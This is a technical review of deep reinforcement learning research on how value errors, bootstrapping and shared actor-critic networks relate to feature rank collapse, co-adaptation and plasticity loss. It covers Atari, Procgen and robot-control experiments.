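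Kumar and colleagues also tried to repair the features directly by penalizing σ₁² − σ_d², the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values. In offline training on 16 Atari games, the penalty improved DQN on all 16, with a median gain of 74.5%, and CQL on 11, with a median gain of 14.1%. In online training, it raised the median score of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, by about 20% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. They accept that the penalty treats a symptom.

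Later work weakened the claim about bootstrapping. Within a year, some of the same researchers found a bootstrapped method whose features behaved much like those of a network trained on Monte Carlo returns. A larger study by Gulcehre and colleagues found that bootstrapping alone is not enough to cause collapse. The practical case for Monte Carlo targets has held up better. In language-model training, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports more stable training rewards when the value network learns from final rewards instead of bootstrapped targets, although it compares rewards and accuracy, not features.

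### When consecutive states get similar features

The bootstrapped method that stayed healthy comes from *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). *DR3* studied a more specific problem than low rank, called feature co-adaptation. Features are co-adapted if the dot product φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′) is large, where (s,a) is the current state-action pair in a bootstrapped update and (s′,a′) is the next one, whose value is used in the target. The dot product can be large because the two feature vectors point in similar directions, are long, or both.

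For a network whose features are frozen, Kumar and colleagues prove that bootstrapped training won't converge if

Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ ‖φ(s,a)‖²

where the sums run over the dataset. With γ = 0.99, training fails once the average dot product exceeds the average squared length of the current features by about 1%. That is possible only if the next pairs have longer features, on average, than the current pairs. If every next pair also appears in the dataset as a current pair, both groups contain essentially the same vectors and the condition can't hold. Whether the targets use actions from the dataset could therefore make a big difference.

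The experiment tested this with four ways of training a value network on 1% of the recorded data from two Atari games:

- Supervised regression used Monte Carlo returns, with no bootstrapping.
- Offline SARSA bootstrapped from the action that the recorded player actually took next.
- TD-learning bootstrapped from the average value of the actions that the recorded player might have taken next.
- Q-learning bootstrapped from the action that the network currently rated highest.

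Supervised regression, offline SARSA and TD-learning all estimate the value of the recorded player's policy. But the dot products levelled off while still small for the first two, and kept growing for TD-learning and Q-learning. Offline SARSA also bootstraps, so the difference must come from actions that are missing from the data. TD-learning uses only actions that the recorded player could plausibly have chosen, but no update trains the network on the values of the missing ones, so the data can't correct errors in them. The experiment compared dot products, not effective rank, so it qualifies the 2020 conclusion but does not strictly overturn it.

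The order of events doesn't quite fit the explanation that uncorrected value errors damage features. The dot products grew while the average predicted value stayed stable. On the game Seaquest, DQN's values eventually exploded, but the dot products had started growing before that. The values may already have been wrong, since errors can cancel out in an average, but the features changed before any inflation was visible.

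Kumar and colleagues explain the growth through random noise in the weight updates. A large network can fit its targets with many different settings of its weights, and noise makes it drift among them. In the simplest version of the theory, the network settles where the following quantity is low:

R = Σ ‖∇Q(s,a)‖² − γ Σ ∇Q(s,a)·∇Q(s′,a′)

Here ∇Q is the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights, which for the output weights is φ. The first sum also appears in ordinary supervised learning, where it favours small gradients. The second comes only from bootstrapping and has a minus sign, so R falls as the dot products grow. In offline SARSA, the first sum limits this effect. Since 2φ·φ′ is never more than ‖φ‖² + ‖φ′‖², R can't drop below (1 − γ)Σ‖φ‖², and the best way to lower it is to keep the features small. An unseen next pair has no term of its own in the first sum, so nothing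 limits the growth of its features.

This theory describes a network that already fits its targets exactly, and the damage it predicts comes from the training procedure. But noise in the targets could contribute to the noise in the updates. If the theory is right, random errors in a reward could increase co-adaptation even if they average to zero. The experiments did not test this by adding noise.

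The proposed remedy, DR3, adds the sum of the dot products to the training loss as a penalty. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, it raised CQL's normalised score, averaged over training, from 78 to 106. In another test, the researchers restarted training from a network that already played well. On the game Asterix, CQL's score fell from about 5,000 to 2,000 within 100 more rounds, even though its training loss stayed small. With the penalty, the score fell only to about 4,300.

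DR3 also usually prevented rank collapse, although the penalty doesn't directly reward a high rank. But effective rank can be a misleading measure of feature quality, as an offline method called REM (random ensemble mixture) shows. REM has many output heads on shared features and randomises their targets. Its features kept a high rank throughout training, probably because the varied targets forced them to stay diverse, as in Lyle and Rowland's work on random rewards. Yet the features were co-adapted and the agent performed poorly. Adding DR3 lowered the rank and improved the scores.

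The angle between feature vectors isn't a reliable warning sign either. On Atari, the features of consecutive pairs pointed in almost the same direction whether or not performance was worsening, so the vectors' lengths matter too. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' later work on self-excitation. Their condition for divergence compares the same two quantities as the convergence result above, but uses the gradients of the whole network instead of just the last layer.

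### Priming an agent on too little data

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing value error itself in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They repeated the priming experiment that Nikishin and colleagues introduced in 2022. A SAC agent collects 1,000 random samples from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. It then makes 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those samples before it collects more data and trains as usual. In the original experiment, primed agents seemed to lose the ability to learn, and Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting to early data.

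Hussing and colleagues found that the predicted values exploded during priming. The task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, so no state can have a value above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, leaving aside the bonus that SAC adds for varied behaviour. Predictions far above 100 are therefore wrong, even if the true values are unknown. The predictions were inflated even on the training data. Overfitting is a poor explanation for this, because an overfitted network would have been accurate on the training data and inaccurate on new samples.

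Longer priming led to larger values and lower returns afterwards. Most agents could still learn, but some first had to spend a long time unlearning the inflated values. In other runs, the values crashed from very high to very low, and the effective rank of the value network's features fell sharply. Hussing and colleagues plotted the rank for three runs with 75,000 priming updates. It dropped when the values diverged, and it dropped most in the run with the strongest divergence. Sometimes the rank recovered once the agent saw new data, which contradicts the common assumption that such a loss is mostly irreversible. If the rank fell too far, the agent got stuck. Hussing and colleagues suspect that a collapsed policy rarely visits anything new, so the network never gets the data that could repair it.

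They then tried several ways of reducing the divergence, including adding a loss that kept the actor's choices close to the actions in the data. With this loss, the values still inflated, but much less. This suggests that the problem starts with overestimating the value of actions the agent has never tried, as in Yue and colleagues' analysis.

Changing the optimiser also affected the divergence. SAC normally uses Adam, which smooths the gradients over time and rescales each one by its recent size. With an optimiser that only smooths, the divergence almost disappeared, and with one that only rescales, it got worse. Both comparisons used bootstrapping and the same samples and rewards, so the size of the value errors depends heavily on the optimiser even when the reward is unchanged.

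The most effective fix was output feature normalisation, which divides the value network's feature vector by its length:

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) / ‖φ(s,a)‖

The normalised features always have length 1, so a predicted value can't be larger than the length of the output weight vector w. To predict large values, the network has to increase these weights instead of its features. With this change, the values stayed at a sensible scale through 100,000 priming updates, and the agent started learning as soon as priming ended. The method also worked in ordinary training. On the unusually hard simulated dog tasks, SAC with normalised features learned well, while standard SAC did no better than a random policy, even with periodic network resets.

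A wrong target can still rotate normalised features, even though it can't lengthen them. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, one step towards a wrong target moved B's features from (0, 1) to (0.8, 1.4) and cut their angle with A's features to about 60°. Normalisation removes the part of the gradient that would lengthen the features, so the same step moves them to (0.8, 1), which becomes (0.62, 0.78) after rescaling. The predicted value rises to about 2 instead of 3, but the angle with A's features falls further, to about 51°.

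Of the three sets of experiments, the one by Hussing and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of value errors. The earlier two changed where the targets came from. This one made the errors much larger or smaller while keeping the samples, the rewards, the number of updates and the use of bootstrapping the same. Hussing and colleagues could also be sure that the inflated values were wrong.

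The experiments didn't control the size of the errors. Each fix for diverging values also changed the actor's behaviour, the optimiser or the features themselves. Normalisation is especially hard to interpret because it acts directly on the features being studied. The plots of effective rank cover only standard priming, so they can't show whether normalisation preserved the rank. With three runs, it isn't clear whether the diverging values damaged the features or the damaged features made the values diverge.

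Some of the harm came from outside the value network. With normalised features, performance dropped slightly when the agent made 32 updates per step instead of 8, and resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of that drop. Hussing and colleagues did not study the actor's features.

### Wrong values or merely large ones

The exploding values in the priming experiment were both wrong and very large, and size alone can damage a network. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed this without reinforcement learning in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They trained a network to map images of handwritten digits to random numbers that were all shifted upwards by the same constant, then trained it on a new set of random numbers. The larger the constant, the worse the network fitted the new targets, even when the new targets had no shift. Layer normalisation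 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The network represented the constant along a single feature direction, which became much larger than the others. According to Klein and colleagues, deep networks tend to encode such a constant in their other weights instead of the output layer's bias term. The earlier example, in which a uniform reward bias cut the effective rank from 2 to 1, may therefore be more realistic than it looks. However, the features in that example still separated the states equally well, whereas Lyle and colleagues found that their networks had become harder to train.

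The network in this experiment was supposed to output the shifted targets, so they were not errors. A state that really is worth 1,000 points should cause the same trouble as one that the critic wrongly values at 1,000. Correct values also grow during training as the policy improves and earns more reward, so attributing the damage in the priming experiment to error would require a comparison with a network trained on equally large but correct values.

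A critic whose values are inflated can still damage its features in this way, whatever the exact mechanism, and correcting the scale of those values should help. But the explanation doesn't apply to errors that leave the average value unchanged, such as when a reward model scores wrong answers slightly higher than right ones.

### Errors of a known size

The most direct test would be to add errors of a known size to the rewards or targets and measure the resulting features. No published study seems to have done all of this, although several have done part of it.

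*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested how noisy rewards affect the performance of value networks, but not how they affect the features those networks learn. It trained the networks offline on Atari and added a random number between 0 and η to every reward, with η set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Performance fell as the noise grew, but it fell more slowly when the network treated value prediction as classification, assigning a probability to each range of values, than when it minimised the squared error. The noise also biases rewards upward, because it is never negative. With η = 1, it adds 0.5 points to the average reward, which raises the value of a state in a long game by up to 50 points at a discount factor of 0.99. The paper studied features only in separate experiments, with networks trained on ordinary rewards.

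More recent studies have the same gap. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrupted between 10% and 40% of the preference labels used to learn a reward. On one robot-arm task, going from 10% to 40% uniform noise cut the average final return from 667 to 40, although results at 10% varied enormously between runs. These returns can't show whether the policy's features suffered or the policy learned the wrong task with undamaged features. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) added six levels of noise to a critic, but only while the critic was helping a frozen actor choose actions, so the noise could change the agent's behaviour but not the actor's features.

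Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, can adjust the bias of their value estimates with a single setting, which is the kind of control needed to test directly how bias affects learned features. However, their encoders are trained to predict what happens next in the environment, not to predict values, so the bias can't directly affect them.

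Measuring an agent's performance is a poor substitute for measuring its features. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) damaged a representation by known amounts and measured the effect on performance. Agents had to reach a given place in a maze, and received a description of the goal based on its exact distance from various landmarks. The study added noise to these distances until the description ranked distant goals in roughly the wrong order. On a large maze, success rates fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The description was an input to the network, not its last hidden layer, but the result shows that an agent can perform almost normally with a badly corrupted representation.

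Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) come closest to measuring the effect of noise inside the critic in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC agents to control three simulated robots and added fixed amounts of random noise to the agents' observations or actions. During training, they tested the critic's plasticity, its ability to learn something new, by adding random offsets to its current predictions to create new targets, then measuring how much of the gap it could close in a fixed number of steps.

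On a task with a running four-legged robot, most agents that failed to beat a random policy had critics that had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noisier observations made this more common. On an easier task with a two-legged robot, noise instead left the critics more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise stopped the agents from settling too early on simple behaviour.

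The results partly support Hussing and colleagues' emphasis on exploding values. With the noisiest observations, a standard SAC agent's values exploded on the four-legged robot and training never recovered. But on a walking humanoid, many agents failed without a comparable rise in values. Layer normalisation was good at preventing the explosion, but the critic still lost some plasticity.

Bordne and Biedenkapp did not make any reward or target wrong by a known amount. Noise in the actions changes how the environment behaves, and a critic could learn correct values for the noisier environment. Noise in the observations hides part of the state, which makes the task harder for any agent, even one with a good critic. Their plasticity test also doesn't show which states the features can still tell apart.

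Kumar and colleagues' gridworld has most of what is needed to test directly how value errors affect features, because its correct values are known. One network could train on Q\* plus a chosen error, such as random noise, a constant offset, or an error that is larger for some actions. A second network could train on correct targets with the same average size and spread, to separate the effect of wrong values from the effect of large ones. Repeating both with bootstrapped targets would show how much the effect grows when errors feed back into the targets, and giving each critic a separate actor would show whether damage to the critic's features also affects the actor's.

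## Large sweeps linking feature rank, value error and performance

Without such an experiment, much of the evidence comes from sweeps, in which researchers train many agents with different settings and look for patterns in the results. Because researchers choose the settings, a sweep can show that a learning rate or an activation function changes the effective rank. It is much weaker evidence that the rank changes the score, because researchers don't set the rank directly. For example, a high learning rate can lower the rank by killing units and lower the score by making updates overshoot. The rank and score would then fall together even if neither affected the other.

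### A correlation that depends on the settings

Kumar and colleagues' 2020 results could suggest that low rank causes poor performance. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on recorded data from three sources: bsuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks; Atari games; and DeepMind Lab, where an agent moves through a 3D world and needs memory. It used Kumar and colleagues' formula for effective rank, so the rank values in the two papers are comparable.

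On Atari, a narrow sweep used only offline DQN, with batches of 32 transitions and three learning rates. Agents with a higher feature rank generally got better scores, though not in every game. The researchers then ran a broad sweep that added other models and covered 12 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and 128 variations in settings such as the activation function, the amount of data and extra training losses. In this sweep, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features scored as well as the best agents in the narrow sweep, while others had a high rank and played badly.

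Part of the difference comes from the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues trained networks in 256 configurations on two games, Asterix and Gravitar. Some networks used ReLU units and others used tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. They compared runs above the median rank with runs below it. With ReLU, the higher-rank runs had normalised scores 0.09 higher on Asterix and 1.15 higher on Gravitar. With tanh, the gaps were 0.01 and 0.19. Gravitar gives rewards rarely and Asterix gives them often, so the link between rank and score may also depend on the task.

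### The three phases of learning

A low rank can mean different things at different points in training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in offline DQN with ReLU units:

| Phase | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple behaviours | Collapses within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, then slowly rises | Low |
| 2. Complex behaviours | Rises, then usually levels off | High |
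| 3. Underfitting | Collapses again, often to 1 | Often collapses too |

The early collapse does no visible harm, and few units are dead when it happens. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple functions that ignore most of the variation on the screen. By phase 3, many ReLU units have died. The rank can't exceed the number of living units, so a layer of 512 units with 500 dead ones has a rank of at most 12.

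DQN went through all three phases on Ms. Pac-Man. On IceHockey it never left phase 1, because the player that generated the data was poor and most of the recorded play was random. In the sweep over 12 learning rates, the rank was low at both extremes because networks with the lowest rates were still in phase 1 and those with the highest had already reached phase 3. With longer training, the highest ranks shifted towards the lower learning rates. Any comparison made after a fixed number of updates therefore includes some networks that have barely started learning and others that can no longer learn.

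### Raising the rank without raising the score

Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 directions in the Atari experiments, more than any other change in the comparison, but it did not improve performance. In DeepMind Lab, the agent's features did not collapse when its recurrent network used tanh, as it normally does, but they did when the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU. The choice of activation function can therefore determine whether features collapse.

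Cutting the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 lowered the final rank by about 54, probably because the slower networks were still in phase 1. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also lowered the rank and produced more dead units, but scores were poor only when the rank was extremely low. The effect of the amount of data was less consistent. In one set of experiments, networks trained on 5% of the Atari data had badly collapsed features and poor scores, but in the comparison on Asterix and Gravitar, the same reduction had no clear effect on rank. Networks trained on half the data sometimes had a higher rank than networks trained on all of it, but played worse.

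A change that raises the rank can even make the agent worse. Gulcehre and colleagues added CURL, an extra loss that trains the features to match a screen with a randomly altered copy of it. A large weight on this loss prevented rank collapse but hurt performance. They speculate that the high rank stopped the network from ignoring irrelevant details.

Despite its much lower feature rank, DQN also outscored behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded player. It handled unfamiliar input better too, keeping more of its original score when the researchers shifted or rescaled the screen during play.

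Çağatan and Akgün (2024) later found the same mismatch in *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss*, which compared agents that learn Atari games from about two hours of play, using several extra losses to improve their features. They expected losses that spread the features over more directions to help by making states easier to tell apart. One such loss did bring an agent within 5% of the best one. But feature rank usually converged to similar values, and where it differed, the differences did not correlate with performance. The same was true of dormant units.

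*PRIME* (2026) studies simulated drones that provide emergency communications. A standard multi-agent version of PPO had a feature rank of about 9 or 10, compared with 7 for the proposed method, but its policy was no better. It also had 40–45% dormant units, compared with 10–18% for the proposed method. *PRIME* attributes the extra rank to noise from the dormant units.

### Value error and rank

In the appendix to their paper, Gulcehre and colleagues trained offline DQN for 20 million updates and compared the final effective rank with the error in the predicted values when the agent played the game. On most Atari games, agents with larger value errors had lower ranks. The exception was IceHockey, where the networks never got past phase 1 and so had low ranks throughout training. Their ranks may have varied too little to show a relationship with value error.

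Gulcehre and colleagues say this correlation makes it more plausible that errors in valuing actions missing from the data cause collapse. But it would also appear if collapse caused the errors. Collapsed features could not reproduce the correct values in Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, so a network whose features collapsed for some other reason would also make larger value errors.

The settings could also cause both problems. At high learning rates, the features of behaviour cloning networks collapsed too, with many dead units and poor scores. Those networks had no value targets, so value error can't have caused the collapse. However, networks trained with bootstrapping collapsed at lower learning rates, which suggests that something about bootstrapping makes the problem worse.

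Another design, called tandem training, trains two networks on the same data. An active agent plays the game and learns from the results, while a passive agent with different starting weights learns from the same batches in the same order. The passive agent ended up with a lower rank and usually a much worse score. Both agents reused the data equally, so reuse can't explain the difference. The passive agent possibly did worse because it never acts on its own mistaken values, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct them. This would fit the value-error explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Gulcehre and colleagues also thought the difference in rank was too small to explain the gap in scores.

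In another version, they copied a partly trained agent and trained only the copy, while the frozen original kept generating data. With Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed flat while its performance collapsed. With Monte Carlo returns, its rank rose and its performance still fell, though less severely on most games. A policy can therefore get much worse without any loss of rank.

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) found that, in 234 SAC runs on simulated robots, rank collapse often accompanied diverging values but could also happen without them. On Walker2d and Ant, both occurred when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per step. On HalfCheetah, the rank collapsed without divergence, and about three quarters of the units were dormant. On Hopper with 16 updates per step, a warning rule flagged a run for diverging values, but the group of runs did not meet the study's definition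 of collapse.

These results also depend on the point from which the fall in rank is measured. In 204 of the 234 runs, the effective rank was highest before the critic had learned anything. Measuring from this peak includes the early drop that Gulcehre and colleagues found harmless. On HalfCheetah, the rank fell by only 5–10% after learning began, whereas on Walker2d and Ant it kept falling.

### When the targets contain no information

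Features can also collapse when the critic's predictions are correct. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may play for a long time without scoring. The true value of every state under its current policy is then zero, so a critic that predicts zero everywhere makes no error. In their 2022 study of capacity loss, Lyle and colleagues found a consistent decline in feature rank only in games where rewards are this rare. The decline was worst in QR-DQN, a version of DQN that uses many outputs to predict the whole distribution of future rewards.

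The feature update from the theory section shows why. If every target is zero, Φ ← Φ + α(y − Φw)wᵀ becomes

Φ ← Φ(I − α·wwᵀ)

With w = (2, 1) and α = 0.1, each step halves the part of the features along (2, 1) and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If a second output with weights (1, −2) is also trained to predict zero, each step halves the features in both directions, and after ten steps they are about a thousandth of their original size. Many outputs with different weights, as in QR-DQN, can shrink the features in every direction this way. Bootstrapped targets slow this shrinkage because they reach zero only when the predictions do.

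This example holds the output weights fixed, but it shows that a target of zero gives the features no differences between states to represent. A network has to keep two states' features apart to predict different values for them, but it gains nothing by doing so if every state has the same value. In a ReLU network, features close to zero are also more likely to get stuck there, because a small change in the weights can make the unit inactive on every input. A faulty reward that was zero everywhere would do the same damage, but one that varied between states might not, since the features would still have differences to represent.

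Lyle and colleagues also trained agents on a version of Pong without the usual penalty when the opponent scores. In one unlucky run, the features collapsed, and the agent learned to play only after they had recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank seems to be necessary for progress but doesn't guarantee it. The order of events fits this view, but only in a single run. The agent may have scored a few points by chance, which would have given the network rewards to predict and restored its features before the average score visibly improved.

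A wider comparison covered the Atari games where Rainbow does not reach human level. Agents with low feature ranks scored less than half the human average, while those with high ranks tended to do better. However, each point in this comparison is a different game, and a game with few rewards is likely to produce both low ranks and low scores, whether or not one affects the other.

The remedies are more informative, because they leave the game's rewards unchanged. One remedy is Lyle and Rowland's extra outputs that predict random rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge they raised the feature rank as well as the score, but they could hurt in games with frequent rewards. Lyle and colleagues therefore proposed a different extra task, Initial Feature Regularisation (InFeR). It adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to keep producing 100 times the values they produced before training started:

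L = Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − 100·gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

Here gᵢ is one of the extra outputs, x is a state, θ is the network's current weights and θ₀ is its initial weights. The targets are unrelated to winning the game, but they differ between states, so the features have to keep differing between states too.

A version of DQN with very simple exploration never scored on Montezuma's Revenge, but adding InFeR let it overtake standard Rainbow in the last 40 million frames of training. InFeR also improved Rainbow's average performance over 57 games, though it slowed learning on some, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and sometimes reversed it.

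Lyle and colleagues tested how InFeR works by giving Rainbow a set of fixed random features alongside its learned ones. This did not help, so giving the output layer more varied features was not enough. InFeR's benefit seems to come from changing how all the layers learn.

*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), a large study outside reinforcement learning, complicates this explanation. It analysed 2,268 small networks trained on artificial tasks whose targets varied along 1 to 64 independent directions. The number of directions had almost no correlation (0.004) with the lowest effective rank observed in the network, which depended instead on the network's depth and activation function. That result concerns collapse in early layers, so it doesn't rule out an effect on the last hidden layer, but it suggests that richer targets may not protect all of a network's features.

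Varied and correct targets can still reduce a network's capacity to learn new ones if they keep changing. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with 30 successive sets of artificial labels. Small networks became worse at learning each new set, although every label was correct for its task. The largest networks, with around a million parameters for 1,000 images, became better at it. Lyle and colleagues also found that DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow lost a modest amount of capacity on most of the Atari games they tested. But in Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, correct targets that changed with the policy did not lower the feature rank. Capacity loss and rank collapse may therefore need separate explanations.

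### Cause or symptom

Klein and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers have found many correlations between damage to networks and poor performance but have rarely established causes. They leave open whether rank collapse drives the loss of learning ability or is a symptom of it. They propose the size of the weights, the gradients and the curvature of the loss as standard measurements, and leave out rank and dormant units. They think problems with the gradients probably come first.

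More recent experiments show why the question is hard to settle. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that as value networks got deeper, dormant units increased while rank, gradients, curvature and scores all fell. Any of these changes could have caused some of the others. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a new method on a simplified version of the game Breakout, where its advantages in rank and score were both largest during the first 40 million steps. The paper acknowledges that this timing can't establish causality.

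*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) compared many methods on two collections of robot-control tasks and found that measures of plasticity loss, overestimation and overfitting correlated differently with performance in each. Layer normalisation and resets reduced overestimation particularly well, even compared with methods designed to do so. Since these techniques also affect the features, an improvement in both features and values doesn't show which came first. In supervised learning, *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that effective rank ordered methods correctly on a sequence of ImageNet tasks, but conflicted with a measure based on the network's weights on CIFAR-100, another image dataset.

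In one language model, a very low feature rank did little immediate harm. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) trained web-browsing agents at different learning rates. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the effective rank of a late layer fell to about two at some learning rates, but 78–95% of the model's top predictions stayed the same. At the highest learning rate, the predictions changed drastically while the rank stayed high.

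The best evidence that rank itself can matter comes from experiments that change it deliberately. *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) added a penalty that kept the features of a robot-control model spread over many directions, and performance improved. A penalty that forced the rank down made a better-performing version of the model worse. However, these features did not come from a critic, and the penalties may have changed more than the rank. Gulcehre and colleagues' experiment with CURL also raised the rank but lowered the scores, so the benefit of extra directions probably depends on what they represent.

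## Comparisons of shared and separate actor and critic networks

An actor's features depend on the losses that train them, which include the value loss when the actor and critic share a trunk. Researchers can remove the value loss's influence by giving the actor its own hidden layers, or by keeping the shared trunk and blocking the value loss's gradient from reaching it. Neither change alters the rewards or the game, so these comparisons are easier to interpret than most sweeps. Many use Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and then play levels they have never seen.

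### When an accurate critic does the damage

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The opening screens show the same situation on different backgrounds, one black and one blue. In both levels, the correct action is to move right towards the goal. A standard PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second, and the only reward is 10 points at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the opening screen is 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 points in the first level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 points in the second.

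Suppose a shared trunk ignores the background, which would suit the actor. Both screens then have the same features and the same predicted value, which is at best the average of their targets, about 7.0. One target is 0.9 above this prediction and the other 0.9 below. In the notation of the theory section, the value loss pushes the features of the two screens in opposite directions, by 0.9·c_v·w and −0.9·c_v·w, until the trunk separates them, which it can easily do using the background. Every target here is correct, so removing the critic's errors would not help.

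The critic's predictions are accurate only because the shared trunk has memorised how long each training level takes. This gives the actor features that identify individual levels, and it may learn behaviour that depends on the background. That behaviour is useless on new levels. The critic's predictions are useless there too, because nothing on the first screen shows how far away the goal is.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorisation. On one Ninja level, a PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost in a straight line during the episode, as the true values do, while the predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. They also trained PPO agents on six different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000, and found that agents trained on more levels had larger value errors but scored better on new levels. This correlation by itself is weak evidence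 about the effect of a shared trunk, because extra levels could make values harder to fit and policies more general even if the actor and critic shared nothing.

### Why separation may not be enough

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that sharing a network between the actor and critic was critical for PPO on Procgen, even though separating them is the obvious remedy. Raileanu and Fergus, describing that comparison, say that training was drastically worse with separate networks and showed no sign of progress on many games. They attribute this to the policy gradient being too sparse and noisy to teach a network to interpret images from scratch.

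*DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) measured this noise on three Atari games. The noise was about 220 times as large as the true gradient for the policy, but only 17.5 times as large for the value loss. A trunk can therefore learn what is on the screen much more easily from the value loss than from the policy gradient.

The same measurements also suggest that the actor could harm the critic. Aitchison and Sweetser trained one network to fit two different curves and added noise to the data for one of them. With enough noise, the network's fit to the other curve also got worse, which did not happen with two separate networks. Noisy policy updates could similarly disturb the features that a critic needs in a shared trunk. The trunk would then cause value errors as well as pass them to the actor.

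### Two ways to train a separate actor

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) separates the networks but still gives the actor some training on values. In its policy phase, the agent collects 32 rounds of data. After each round, it trains the actor with the PPO loss and the value network with the value loss. Then comes an auxiliary phase, which trains the actor's network on the stored data from all 32 rounds using

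L = ½(V_head − V_target)² + β·KL(π_old ‖ π)

V_head is an extra output on the actor's network, used only to train the network's hidden layers. The KL term measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the phase began. Penalising this movement lets the features change while the agent's behaviour stays nearly the same.

PPG learned faster than a well-tuned PPO agent in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version that blocks the value gradient during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version. This suggests that a shared trunk can support both the policy and the value function, and that PPO learns more slowly because it trains the trunk on both losses at once.

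Raileanu and Fergus chose a different extra task. In their method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), the actor's network predicts the advantage of each action it took, and a separate value network supplies the targets. Advantages depend less on the length of a level than values do. In the Ninja example, standing still for one step delays the reward and lowers the value by 1%, which is 0.079 points in the short level and 0.061 in the long one. These reductions differ by only 0.018 points, while the values differ by 1.8, so encoding the background helps the network much less.

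The advantage head still exposes the actor to the critic's errors. In the corridor example, a faulty critic gave the side door an advantage of +1.1 instead of −2.5. That wrong number already affects the policy loss, and an advantage head would also train the actor's hidden layers to predict it. PPG has a similar weakness because errors in its value targets reach the actor during the auxiliary phase. *DNA* proposes an algorithm that exposes the actor more directly, by training the actor's extra head on the value network's own predictions. The actor's features would then learn to reproduce any systematic error in those predictions.

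A second version, IDAAC, is designed to remove information about time from the actor's features. A small extra network, the discriminator, takes the features of two screens from the same episode and predicts which came first. The actor's hidden layers are trained to make the discriminator assign a 50% probability to each order. If this works, the features can't be used to tell how many steps remain, and they are also less likely to encode which level the agent is in.

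Raileanu and Fergus compared these methods after 25 million steps on each game. The scores below are averages over all 16 games, with PPO set to 100 separately for training levels and new levels:

| Method | What trains the actor's hidden layers | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy and value losses together | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Policy loss, with value prediction in a separate phase | 144.5 | 152.2 |
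| DAAC | Policy loss and advantage prediction | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | As DAAC, plus the discriminator | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, and DAAC and IDAAC did best on new ones. One would expect this if value prediction speeds up learning but also encourages memorisation. The discriminator added only 1.4 points on new levels, well within the variation between runs.

In a smaller experiment on four games, Raileanu and Fergus tested the choice of extra task by making the actor's extra head predict values instead of advantages. They kept DAAC's separate value network, and scores on new levels fell. They also added an advantage head to ordinary PPO with a shared trunk, which generalised worse than DAAC too. These results fit their explanation, but they acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps. In later tests across Procgen,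 Garcin and colleagues found that adding advantage prediction to the actor made no noticeable difference to performance.

### What separate networks learn

Garcin and colleagues also measured the features directly using mutual information, I(X;Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For example, if an agent trains equally often on two levels, features that always identify the level carry log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about it, and features that are the same in both levels carry none.

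They trained PPO on Procgen with shared and separate networks and compared four quantities. Z stands for the features at one step and Z′ for the features at the next. The figures are changes relative to the shared trunk:

| Measure | What a high value means | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | The features identify the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | The features predict the rewards still to come | +37% | +41% |
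| I((Z,Z′);A) | Two consecutive sets of features reveal the action taken between them | +23% | −48% |
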